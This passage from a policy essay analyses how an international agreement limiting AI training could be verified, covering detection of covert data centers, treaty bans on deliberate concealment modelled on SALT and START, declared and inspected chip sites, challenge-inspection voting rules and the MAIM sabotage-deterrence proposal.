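The percentages are small, but the median estimate in the same discussion is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. For that to be no more than 1.4 per cent of the total, the world would need at least

1.5 million ÷ 0.014 = 107 million H100-equivalents,

so the scenario assumes a very large supply of chips by the time of the deal. At the rate used in the table, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁷ operations in about eight days. The median does not take into account the chance that the United States would discover the programme later. The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. The group's members had different intuitions about covert programmes, and *Additional research for Plan A* describes their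 uncertainty as substantial.

A secret data center needs technicians, suppliers and researchers, any of whom might reveal a site that satellites and sales records miss. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international verification at every size of cluster. They expect governments to sign an international agreement only if many people are worried about AI, in which case some of those working on a secret project would be worried too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They see whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as major parts of verification and satellite images as a supplement, but call the effectiveness of all three "unclear". Whistleblowing, for instance, depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Their caution seems right for small sites, which employ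 fewer people and which satellites are most likely to miss.

### What could change the picture

More efficient chips make a site of a given computing capacity harder to see, because it needs less power and cooling. Omaha shows how quickly this could happen. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW of IT power. Its capacity per megawatt would rise from

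199,000 ÷ 237 = 840 to 904,000 ÷ 395 = 2,290 H100-equivalents.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 12 MW if each one draws 1.2 kW. At 0.44 kW each, it needs 4.4 MW, well below the size at which Clymer's program worked. Scher and colleagues would ban research into more efficient chips, partly because such chips make data centers easier to conceal.

A state could also spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in this technique could let sites with around 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. Twenty of them would have 100,000 chips without any single site that large. But every extra site is another one to find. If a rival had only a 10 per cent chance of discovering each site, and the chances were independent, all twenty would stay hidden with a probability of

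0.9²⁰ = 0.12.

The chances of finding each site would not be fully independent, because one government would be hiding all the sites in similar ways. But finding one site might lead investigators to the others through shared suppliers or staff. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret under a combination of detection methods. That is plausible for a large operation, but less so for a few small sites under a strict limit.

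The largest data centers are becoming easier to see. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need as much electricity as the population of Seattle and more land than 450 soccer fields. No government could plausibly keep a site like that secret. If developers need campuses of this size to build the most capable models, a rival will at least know where the main projects are. But the same growth increases the total number of chips, so diverting 1 per cent of them yields more chips each year.

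Most of the detection estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. A state could try to conceal the building, its heat, its power supply, or the purchases and people behind it. Combining methods helps, but electricity records and satellite images of cooling equipment are less independent than they seem, because using less power makes a site harder to find by either method. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They also note that researchers have barely studied active concealment. Intelligence agencies may know more than they publish, but the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that they develop ways to monitor AI computing without the monitored country's cooperation.

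## What would count as deliberate concealment of an AI facility?

Most methods of finding AI data centers work best when nobody is hiding them, so governments negotiating an AI agreement would have reason to revive the old ban on concealment. Only one published draft appears to do so. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI, and its Article X includes a promise "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". The wording is the same as that of the 1972 promise, except for the name of the agreement.

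*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the draft, contains the same ban in its *Article X*. It is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

### The old words in a new agreement

Neither version defines deliberate concealment, though Scher and colleagues' version defines twenty other terms. Their commentary on Article X cites the ABM Treaty as a precedent for relying on national technical means and not interfering with them, but does not discuss the ban on concealment. Another article forbids states to conceal chips, and its commentary also cites earlier bans on interference. A ban on interference does not cover all concealment, since a shed over a silo hides the silo without interfering with the satellites.

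The draft also omits the exemption for current practices in *SALT I* (1972) and has no exemption for weather shelters. A company that had always built in a way that blocked the view would have to argue that the concealment was not deliberate.

The ban on concealment applies to every provision of the agreement, so it would cover far more than it did in 1972, when SALT I limited a few kinds of launcher. The AI draft limits training runs, chips, chip factories and research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some forbidden research might need only a few people and ordinary hardware, so almost anything an AI laboratory keeps private could be relevant to compliance.

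The ban on concealment may not apply to a building site. The draft's rules on declaring hardware apply to groups of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. An unfinished building has no chips in it, so a state could argue that it may conceal the site until the chips arrive. By then a rival would have missed its best chance to watch the cooling and power equipment go in. The *New START Treaty* avoided this argument by stating when each weapon began to count under the treaty. A silo counted once its door was in place and closed, and a bomber once its airframe left the assembly building. An AI agreement could likewise count a data center from the day its builders install the first large transformer or cooling unit.

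The two versions also differ on who would decide whether something was deliberate concealment. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China initially make up the Executive Council and must agree on its decisions, so either could apparently block a finding against itself. In the book version, a majority of fifteen members would decide. Both versions give the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, which is much faster than the SALT commission worked.

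### Four questions

No published commentary seems to apply the clause to particular buildings. The wording and history of the missile treaties suggest four questions that a government could ask:

1. Does the hidden thing bear on a specific limit in the agreement?
2. Does hiding it make it harder for a rival's remote sensors to check that limit?
3. Did the builder already do this before the agreement, or do similar companies do it where no rival has a reason to look?
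4. Would the builder have chosen this design if nobody had been watching?

A measure looks like deliberate concealment if the answers are yes, yes, no and no. These questions and the verdicts that follow are inferences from the old treaties, and a real commission might decide differently.

Intent comes last because satellites cannot observe it. But a rival can often see that a design costs more or cools less well than the alternatives. If a builder chooses such a design and it also blocks the view of the equipment, the builder needs a good explanation. The same is true if the builder rejects an equally good design that would leave the equipment visible.

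### Roofs, tunnels and generators

Cooling fans are loud, and a town might demand that a data center do something about the noise. A roof over the fans would also stop a rival from counting them. Google's building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with an estimated capacity of 210.5 MW. If a roof hid three of them, an analyst who counted the rest would estimate

210.5 × 4/7 = 120 MW.

Under the four questions, a wall around the cooling towers would be acceptable because it would reduce the noise and leave the towers visible from above. A solid roof would be suspicious because it would hide the towers from above and make the cooling worse by trapping some of the hot air that the fans blow upwards.

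New START exempted weather shelters from its ban on concealment, while SALT II banned shelters over missile silos if they impeded verification. The SALT II rule would suit cooling equipment better, because this equipment normally stands outdoors and an exemption for shelters would let an owner hide the best evidence of a site's size. An owner who really needs a roof could offer to open it on request, as the Soviet Union did with its missile garages.

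An underground hall hides little if the state has declared it. A satellite can't see the chips in an ordinary building either. It can see the cooling and power equipment, and an underground hall also has to get rid of its heat. If that equipment stands in the open and matches the declaration, the hall probably isn't deliberate concealment. The bigger worry is that the owner could later dig more chambers out of sight. A duty to announce new excavation would help, and so would inspections.

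The clause does not forbid a state from burying a hall to protect it from attack, but doing so would work against another aim of the draft. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in known places partly so that other states can disable them if the owner breaks the agreement.

A data center that runs on its own gas turbines would not be concealing them merely by staying off the grid. It may not appear in any power company's records, but those records are not national technical means, and the company may have wanted to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. The turbines still have exhaust stacks and give off heat. Disguising the stacks as part of a factory would count as concealment. If governments want electricity figures to estimate how much computing a site has done, they will have to require owners to report them.

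### Shell companies, moving chips and secrets

A shell company hides a building's owner but not the building itself. Companies often buy land this way so that the seller does not raise the price. Hiding the owner makes satellite images harder to interpret, because analysts usually guess the type of chip from who owns the site. But the ban probably does not cover concealing a name from a company register, even deliberately, because a register is not a remote sensor. The duty to declare sites is a better protection. If the state has reported the location and the chips, the name on the deed matters much less, and if it has not, the failure to declare is already a violation.

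Moving chips between sites can defeat a count, just as moving missiles between shelters can. Suppose a state declares 20,000 chips, half at each of two sites, but has 25,000. If inspectors count one site at a time, the state can move the extra 5,000 to the site they are not visiting before each inspection. Timing deliveries around inspections has no commercial purpose, so this would be deliberate concealment if the state also hid the trucks or their cargo from a rival's sensors.

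The draft regulates chip transfers separately from its concealment clause. It requires 14 days' notice of every planned transfer, and in the version by Scher and colleagues the agreement's technical body must also approve the transfer. States may not move chips in groups too small to require declaration "to defeat monitoring". But in an emergency, a state can move chips for safety or security reasons and report the move as soon as practicable. START I had a similar exception for missiles in a crisis.

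Encrypted network traffic resembles encrypted missile telemetry, but data centers routinely encrypt their traffic to protect customers' bank details and medical records, whereas large-scale encryption was a visible change in Soviet missile tests. START I's near-total ban on encryption was tolerable because missile telemetry carried no private data. A similar ban would be much harder to accept for a data center that serves millions of people every day.

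Encryption also hides less than it seems to, because a listener can still see how much data is moving and when. Suppose two sites train a model together. If the model has 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each takes up two bytes, a full copy is 200 gigabytes. At 25 gigabits a second, the speed above which the draft treats connected chips as one cluster, sending it would take

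200 × 8 ÷ 25 = 64 seconds.

Sites might compress their updates or send them less often, but regular bursts of data between two data centers would still be a clue. Ordinary encryption should be lawful because it doesn't hide these bursts. Filling the gaps between them with meaningless data to disguise them would probably count as concealment, unless the company could show that it did so to protect its customers.

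Ordinary commercial secrecy is the easiest case. Fences, guards and confidentiality agreements keep out competitors and visitors but do not interfere with satellite monitoring. Article X requires the body that collects information under the agreement to protect commercial and state secrets, but it does not give states a general right to withhold them. The article would also cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped an employee from reporting hidden chips or an undeclared data center. An employer could still forbid staff to tell a competitor how a model works.

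### Would a laboratory have to let spies into its network?

Both versions of the draft include "cyber" capabilities among national technical means, alongside satellites and aircraft, and Article X forbids interference with a rival's national technical means. Suppose American intelligence breaks into a Chinese laboratory's network to check for a forbidden training run, and the laboratory's engineers notice the intruder and fix the vulnerability. It is unclear whether China would have violated Article X.

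Read literally, the draft might mean that it did, at least if the Chinese government ordered the repair. The promise not to interfere does not include the word "deliberate", so it might not matter that the engineers thought they were dealing with thieves. This omission mattered less in 1972, because it is hard to jam a satellite by accident, whereas computer networks routinely block intruders automatically.

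The literal reading would defeat the agreement's purpose. A network open to inspectors is also open to sabotage and to criminals, who could steal a powerful model and spread it. Article XII of the draft allows cyber operations against a state trying to build superintelligence, and the commentary by Scher and colleagues cites Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. A spy who can read a laboratory's files may also be able to damage them. No government would knowingly leave its networks this exposed, and the general rules for interpreting treaties, which require attention to a treaty's purpose, count against reading the agreement to demand it.

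Another reading relies on the requirement that states use national technical means in keeping with international law. If breaking into a foreign network is unlawful, the agreement does not protect the intruder, and the laboratory can remove it. The Soviet Union could likewise shoot down an American spy plane without breaking SALT I. But states disagree about when hacking for intelligence is unlawful, so they would also disagree about when the agreement protects an intruder.

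On the most sensible reading, which is narrower, cyber capabilities include measuring the traffic on a public cable but not entering a private network. The draft's list ends with "other remote-sensing capabilities", which suggests that everything on it observes from a distance. The commentary on Article X supports this, since it describes national technical means as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing, and doesn't mention cyber. On this reading, a laboratory could fix its software and expel intruders, but its government could not jam equipment that measures traffic from outside.

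Negotiators should add a sentence saying that nothing in the article limits a state or company in protecting its networks from unauthorised access. This would be safer than only deleting the word "cyber", because the definition says only what national technical means "includes", and a government could still argue that hacking counts. Governments would give up little by agreeing to this, since they would keep trying to spy on each other anyway. The missile treaties similarly allowed each side to hide its submarines and hunt for the other's.

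If verification needs information from inside a data center, the two sides could agree on measuring devices and promise not to interfere with them. Engineers would then know which connections to leave alone. The sentence protecting network security should not excuse tampering with an agreed device or feeding it false data.

### Binding private companies

The silos and submarines covered by the SALT treaties belonged to governments, but private companies own most of the largest American data centers. Article X does not clearly apply to these companies, because each state promises only that it will not "use" deliberate concealment. In the draft's article on training, by contrast, each state also promises not to permit forbidden training by anyone within its jurisdiction.

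Under the general law of state responsibility, a company's actions usually count as the state's only in limited circumstances, such as when the state directs or controls them. If an American company covered its cooling towers on its own initiative, the American government could say that it had concealed nothing, even if it welcomed the result. China could make the same argument about its private companies, though a rival would probably suspect that the state was behind them. Adding "or permit any entity within its jurisdiction to use" to the ban on concealment would cover most of these cases.

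Each state would then need a law binding its own companies. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which, with regulations from the Commerce Department, applied that convention to American companies. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol's ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A law on concealment could require a data center's owner to give notice before covering outdoor equipment, and let the government order the cover removed. It should apply to landlords as well as chip owners, because the company that owns the chips may only rent the building.

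Baker thinks AI verification, like nuclear verification, would likely need to restrict both government and corporate activity. He also finds that nuclear negotiators were under pressure to avoid new legislation and to protect their industries' competitiveness. Nearly all states have still accepted a duty to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. AI companies could expect to keep their property too, since Scher and colleagues would leave large data centers in private hands, under monitoring.

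Concealment is harder to deal with at foreign sites. An American company might run chips in a third country, with staff in a fourth. The government of the country where the building stands is in the best position to order a roof removed, but if it has not joined the agreement, it has made no promise about concealment. The draft tries to keep chips out of such countries, but some will already be there. The United States would have to forbid its companies from hiding them abroad.

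### What is "current practice" in a fast-changing industry?

SALT I's exemption for current practices gave both sides a baseline for judging new covers. An AI agreement without such an exemption would leave many existing sites open to challenge. Chinese substations are often inside plain buildings, and Amazon's standard data center has no outdoor cooling fans. Both designs make a site harder to recognise, though neither is likely to be an attempt to fool satellites.

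Copying the 1972 exemption would cause a different problem, because the largest AI data centers now go from empty land to operation in under two years. If the exemption covered only construction practices in use on the day of signature, it would soon apply to few new sites. If it covered whatever companies currently do, a state could introduce concealment gradually and call each step normal. The much larger shelters the United States put over its Minuteman silos after 1972 show how easily this happens.

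The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) suggests a better approach. It set a baseline for each type of missile. For missiles already in testing, many of the rules used the record as of 1 May 1979. For the one new type of light ICBM each side could introduce, the baseline was the missile's size and weight at the twenty-fifth test launch or the last launch before deployment, whichever came first. After that, the treaty's usual margin of 5 per cent applied.

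An AI agreement could do the same for building designs. When a company opened the first data center of a new design, it would register the number and position of the cooling units, generators and substations. Later buildings of that design would have to match. With the same margin, a design with 200 visible cooling units could have up to ten more or fewer without a new entry. Existing designs would go on the register as they stood, so Amazon could keep building without outdoor fans but could not start hiding its generators without registering the change.

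New designs would need some explanation. New START required each side to hold exhibitions showing the distinguishing features of new weapon types. It also required a state that thought its actions might look ambiguous to take steps to preserve confidence, for instance by giving information in advance. A company planning a noise barrier could have its government send the drawings before construction began, which would be easier than resolving a dispute about motives afterwards.

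This system would be harder to run for data centers than for missiles. New START listed only eight existing types of ICBM for the United States and Russia together, while AI companies may change their buildings with each generation of chips. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would slow those changes by restricting chip research. If an agreement let chip design continue, the register would need frequent revision.

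## What would a system of declared, open and inspectable AI sites look like?

A system of declared sites requires states to disclose facilities, whereas a ban on concealment only limits what they may hide. The most detailed proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would gather most AI chips into monitored data centers, keep inspectors there, and allow short-notice inspections elsewhere. Some other proposals rely more on the threat of sabotage, and others explain how to check what chips are doing but don't specify where the chips should be.

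### Gathering the chips

The draft's threshold of 16 H100s applies to the combined capacity of a group of chips. Chips count as a group if they are in one place, are connected by fast links, or work together on a task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. H100s often come eight to a server, so the rules cover a building with three such servers but not one with two, which is exactly at the limit.

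Each state would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find these clusters, list them and bring them into declared facilities. It would also have to give the agreement's technical body a register of the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them, and update it at least every 90 days. Large data centers could stay where they are once they had monitoring equipment. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data center and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. If the American government seized chips for this purpose, the Constitution would require it to pay for them.

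Under the plan, authorities would register the largest clusters first, starting with those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, then those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 12 days to reach the agreement's training limit of 10²⁴ operations, and one of 100 chips about 117 days, so both would be registered shortly before they could break the limit. Clusters just under the next threshold could break it before they were registered. One with 9,000 chips could reach the limit in 31 hours but might stay off the register for ten days, long enough to do so seven times.

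Scher and colleagues expect owners to have reported all covered clusters by day 100. But they give the authorities until the second year to find those with 16 to 100 chips, well past the agreement's 120-day deadline. The delay matters because a cluster of 90 chips could break the limit in 130 days.

The draft also restricts where a state can put its chips. Inspectors must be able to reach every site, for instance within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. States should try to keep AI chips apart from other computers to make monitoring easier, though Scher and colleagues concede that this may not be worth the effort. States must not use so many sites that monitoring all of them becomes infeasible.

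The AI draft goes further than the missile treaties' bans on concealment because it restricts dispersal itself, though it sets no maximum number of sites. START I let a state spread its mobile launchers over a huge area as long as they could still be counted. Under the AI draft, the technical body could tell a state to consolidate further. But the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, can each veto that body's decisions, so either could refuse to gather its chips into fewer places.

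Scher and colleagues see no workable alternative for now except destroying the chips, because current chips lack the security features that would let a rival monitor them remotely. They cite an estimate by Aarne and colleagues (2024) that such features would take two to five years to develop. Owners would then have to replace their chips or refit them, which Scher and colleagues think might take another one or two years. If this worked, states might eventually get back some freedom to disperse their chips.

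### Living with inspectors

Inspectors can check a missile silo in an afternoon, but a data center can switch from permitted work to a forbidden training run within hours. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring of declared sites. The technical body would choose the methods, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If these methods did not provide enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

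This much supervision has precedents. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. But a seal on a container of uranium only has to show that nobody has opened it, whereas inspectors would have to monitor a data center while it keeps working.

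Inspectors could replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones, which would let the owner go on serving customers but make it hard to train a large model. With 2025 methods, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to answer questions with a finished one. Inspectors could also ask the owner to declare each job, then rerun some of the jobs to check whether the results match.

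Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would remain legal under supervision. Before each run, the owner would have to hand over information about the code and data, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Either country could stop the other's run by withholding approval.

The draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive military and intelligence sites. Scher and colleagues include this to make the agreement more acceptable, since military and intelligence agencies may own large clusters that have nothing to do with AI. The concession is probably necessary, but it also makes these sites the obvious place for a government to cheat.

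### Who can order an inspection?

Monitoring declared sites does not reveal undeclared chips, so the draft also provides for challenge inspections. A state with credible information about a suspicious site can ask the Executive Council to order one. If the council agrees, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, foreign officials may watch the site and search the people and vehicles that leave it. Each country faces at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

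The two versions of the draft differ on how the council decides. In Scher and colleagues' version, the council decides by consensus, so either of its initial members, the United States or China, could block an inspection on its own territory or an ally's. In the version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article III reserves five of the council's fifteen seats for the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and fills the other ten by election. No member has a veto, and the council would try to reach consensus for up to 24 hours before voting. A majority of those present and voting would apparently be enough. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could send inspectors into the United States or China.

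The majority rule is better for catching cheats, but it requires much more of the great powers. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. They keep the council small so that its members can change the agreement quickly. The drawback is that challenge inspections would work best against countries without a seat on the council and worst between the two countries that most need reassurance about each other.

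A large training run at a declared site cannot start unless both countries approve, so a disagreement keeps the chips idle. Inspectors also need both countries' approval to enter an undeclared site, but there a disagreement protects the host by keeping them out.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections, handles disagreement differently. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. If the council had only two members, both would have to vote to stop an inspection, and the country that requested it would be very unlikely to do so. Copying this rule would in effect give the United States and China a right to inspect each other, much as START I gave each side a quota of inspections that the other could not refuse. They might still not use that right, and no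 member of the convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years.

Both versions of the AI draft also give the host country a say in who inspects it. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must both approve the team. The draft calls for the agency to maintain lists of approved inspectors, which would prevent this from causing delay, but only if a country could not remove names after learning of a request.

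A country that failed to get an inspection would still have its own intelligence services. Under the consensus version, the technical body must also pass everything it learns to both the United States and China. If the evidence was credible, Article XII would let a state sabotage or even attack the site as a last resort, and the council would review the action afterwards. Blocking an inspection could therefore be risky for the host, because it would remove one of the few peaceful ways to settle the matter.

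### Openness backed by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) put the threat of sabotage at the center of *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state bidding for AI dominance would provoke its rivals to disable the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and if necessary with missiles, and that this prospect might deter the state from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

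MAIM depends on rivals finding and stopping dangerous projects while leaving harmless ones alone. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not kill many people. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand transparency, including inspections. A rival that could see what a data center was doing would be less likely to attack one that only served customers. They suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether the site had complied, which would reveal less to the rival than a human inspector might.

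Openness has a different purpose here than in the agreement by Scher and colleagues, where inspectors check whether states are keeping to an agreed limit on training. Under MAIM there may be no such limit, and inspectors would help a rival decide whether to attack. A data center's owner might still prefer to let them in, since a closed site could look more threatening than it is. But *Superintelligence Strategy* has no register of chips, no deadline for declaring them and no fixed number of inspections. States would have to bargain over these while threatening each other's data centers.

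Scher and colleagues considered requiring remote sites and decided against it. They think that if a state violated the agreement, others could probably shut down its data centers without much harm to people nearby. They also note that many modern data centers are already near cities. But they accept that another agreement might treat AI data centers as military facilities, and in their own plan for consolidating chips they allow that some of the large sites may eventually have to move away from population centers.

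The argument about harm depends on how a state disables a site. A cyberattack on the cooling system or a cut power line need not hurt anyone nearby. A missile might, and the draft permits military action as a last resort. Data centers are already near cities, which is a good reason not to move existing ones but a weaker reason to let companies build new ones there. Companies can build even the largest sites quickly, so a rule for new sites alone could cover a large share of the world's AI computing within a few years.

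Remote sites would not have to be harder to inspect. A data center in the Nevada desert could easily meet the 12-hour standard if it were a few hours' drive from Las Vegas, which has international flights. Companies would object more to the cost of bringing power lines, fibre-optic cables and staff to the desert.

### Would any of these designs ban hardening?

A declared and inspected site can still be very hard to destroy. Iran had declared its uranium-enrichment plant at Fordow to the IAEA, whose inspectors visited it, but the plant was deep inside a mountain. Scher and colleagues cite the American airstrikes of June 2025, which were partly aimed at disabling the plant, as a precedent for enforcing an AI agreement. But the United States used its heaviest bunker-busting bombs, which Israel did not have, so knowing exactly where the plant was did not enable every rival to destroy it.

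The draft by Scher and colleagues does not forbid building an AI facility inside a mountain, as Iran did with its uranium enrichment plant at Fordow. A state could put 100,000 chips underground and still satisfy the rules on declaration and access by registering them, installing the cameras and admitting inspectors. But other states would find it much harder to disable the chips if the owner broke the agreement.

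*Superintelligence Strategy* does not propose a ban on hardening either, although its whole approach depends on data centers staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a very large data center would take much longer and cost far more than building one above ground, and that a rival could interfere before it was finished. That may be true of the largest sites today, but it is a prediction about what states will choose to build and wouldn't stop a government willing to pay and wait.

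A ban on all hardening would be difficult to write, because some protection is desirable. Monitored sites need walls, locks and guards to prevent chip theft, and any data center should survive a storm. Negotiators could more easily ban something that inspectors can measure, such as putting AI chips more than a few metres underground. This rule would be much narrower than a ban on strong buildings, and satellites would have a good chance of seeing the excavation.

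Another approach would make hardening matter less. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could install off switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips, even those inside a mountain. They leave this out of their draft in favour of milder measures. Governments might resist it because each would worry that the other would press the switch in an unrelated crisis, or that a hacker would find it. The draft does list remote deactivation among the possible monitoring methods, but gives control of it to the Executive Council. In a council that needs consensus, a country would have to agree to the shutdown of its own chips.

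### Checking the computing wherever it is

Two reports from 2025 focus less on where chips should be than on how to learn what they are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. Three rely on equipment: security features built into the chips, devices that tap the network links between them, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

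Having several layers helps because a cheat has to defeat all of them. If a state learned to falsify the reports from its chips, the network taps would still record traffic that does not fit the declared work, and an engineer might still reveal the deception. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some of the equipment does not exist yet or still needs thorough testing.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues for Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, examines several possible agreements and finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technical advances. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and about how far states would cooperate. These assumptions make the finding more encouraging, but the finding does not mean that the equipment is ready to install.

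Both schemes have to check that declared chips are doing what their owner says and look for chips that nobody has declared. Most of the new equipment helps only with the first task, because a network tap can monitor only a data center where someone has installed it. To find undeclared chips, verifiers would have to rely on the intelligence, sales records and human sources that governments already use.

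The table compares the designs. The entries for Scher and colleagues follow the consensus version of their agreement.

| | Scher and colleagues | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Oxford report; Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | Yes, above 16 H100-equivalents | No register; states press each other for transparency | Yes, for the computing that an agreement covers |
| Consolidated | Yes, into few enough sites to monitor | No rule | Not the focus |
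| Remote from cities | Not required | Recommended | Not the focus |
| Unhardened | No ban | No ban, but depends on sites staying vulnerable | Not the focus |
| Inspected | Continuously, plus up to 20 challenge inspections a year per country | Yes, if rivals can negotiate it | Yes, with several overlapping methods |
| Open to disablement | Yes, as a last resort | Yes, as the main deterrent | Left to the agreement |

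None of these designs appears to ban hardening outright. They are also more compatible than the table might suggest. Scher and colleagues cite both verification reports as sources for their own monitoring, and an agreement could combine their register with the remote sites that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

### From a data center in Ohio to a factory in Texas

Suppose that the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has just come into force, and that an American company owns a data center in Ohio where it runs existing models for customers on 20,000 H100s. Because the site has more than 10,000 chips, inspectors arrive on the first day. Foreign and American officials make sure no chips leave, check the serial numbers against the company's records, and begin installing cameras and sensors. A nearby university later gives 14 days' notice and moves its 400 chips into the building, and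 its researchers keep using them from their offices.

The chips in Ohio are now easy to count, so the company's best chance to cheat is to lie about what they are doing. Say it secretly uses 1 per cent of the site's capacity, equal to 200 chips, for a forbidden training run. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, the run would reach the limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (200 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵) = about 5 million seconds,

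or 58 days. The company hides the run by declaring it as ordinary customer work. If inspectors pick ten declared jobs at random every day and rerun them, they check 580 in that time. With 1 per cent of the declarations false, the chance that they miss every false one is

0.99⁵⁸⁰ = 0.003.

The company would almost certainly fail. This assumes that the jobs are of similar size, that a rerun always exposes a false declaration, and that the company cannot predict which jobs the inspectors will choose. Real checks would be less reliable, because the same job can give slightly different results each time it runs. But inspectors could miss half the false declarations they tested and still have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

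The company could instead try to smuggle chips out as scrap. If one chip in twenty failed each year, it could write off 1,000 of them, some of which might still work. Scher and colleagues address this by counting a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. Because 1,000 working chips could be used to exceed the training limit well before the next 90-day update of the register, cameras and supervision at the site would have to reveal that they were missing sooner.

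Now suppose that Chinese analysts notice new chillers and a larger power supply at an old factory in Texas that is not on the register. They suspect it holds 1,000 chips that someone hid before the agreement began. The monitoring equipment in Ohio can't help them, so China asks for a challenge inspection.

Under the consensus version, the United States can refuse the inspection. The factory may contain a hidden data center, or it may do secret military work unrelated to AI, and China can't easily tell which. A good compromise would be to show inspectors enough to rule out a data center while keeping the rest of the factory covered. But the draft does not require the United States to offer this if the council never approves the inspection.

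Under the majority version, the council might need 24 hours to try for consensus before it votes, and the United States would then have another 24 to open the factory. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 1,000 chips in 125 servers weigh

125 × 130 = 16,250 kilograms,

or roughly one lorry load. Foreign officials may search vehicles leaving the site only after the council has called for the inspection. If the United States hears of the request when the debate begins, it has up to a day to remove the servers before anyone has the right to stop the lorry. A satellite might see it leave, but not what is inside. The council could close this gap by allowing the search of vehicles from the moment a state makes a request.

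The chillers, cables and electrical equipment would be much harder to remove overnight. Inspectors who found an empty hall with enough cooling for 1,000 chips would have good reason to be suspicious, although the draft does not make an empty hall a violation. They could ask for the building's electricity bills and interview the people who installed the equipment. A whistleblower among those installers might reveal what the hall was used for sooner than the inspectors could work it out.

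The annual limit of 20 inspections would constrain China if it had many such suspicions. China would need almost seven years to visit each of the 137 known American cryptocurrency mines once, even if it inspected nothing else. Scher and colleagues also want to investigate all sites with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants. The host would have to open most of these sites voluntarily, or the limit would have to rise.

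If the United States and China had only MAIM, China could act without anyone's vote. It could break into the factory's network, cut its power or threaten worse. But it would not have the register, which is how it knew that the factory was undeclared. If the chillers turned out to be cooling frozen food, China would have sabotaged a warehouse, and the United States would have to decide whether to believe it was a mistake.

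## What would openness give away to a rival?

Inspections good enough to catch a forbidden training run could also show a rival where a country's AI chips are, how many it has and how its laboratories train their models. A government may therefore refuse inspections even if it does not plan to cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to limiting weapons.

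### How much access is enough, and how much is too much?

An arms race is expensive, and two states could in principle save the money by agreeing to the balance of power it would produce. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could end its rival's fear by letting it look anywhere it wanted, and they explain why states don't do that.

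It begins with the premise that a deal must reveal enough to deter cheating. In their mathematical model, one state may arm in secret while the other tries to detect it. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, the deal can hold only if

[p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k.

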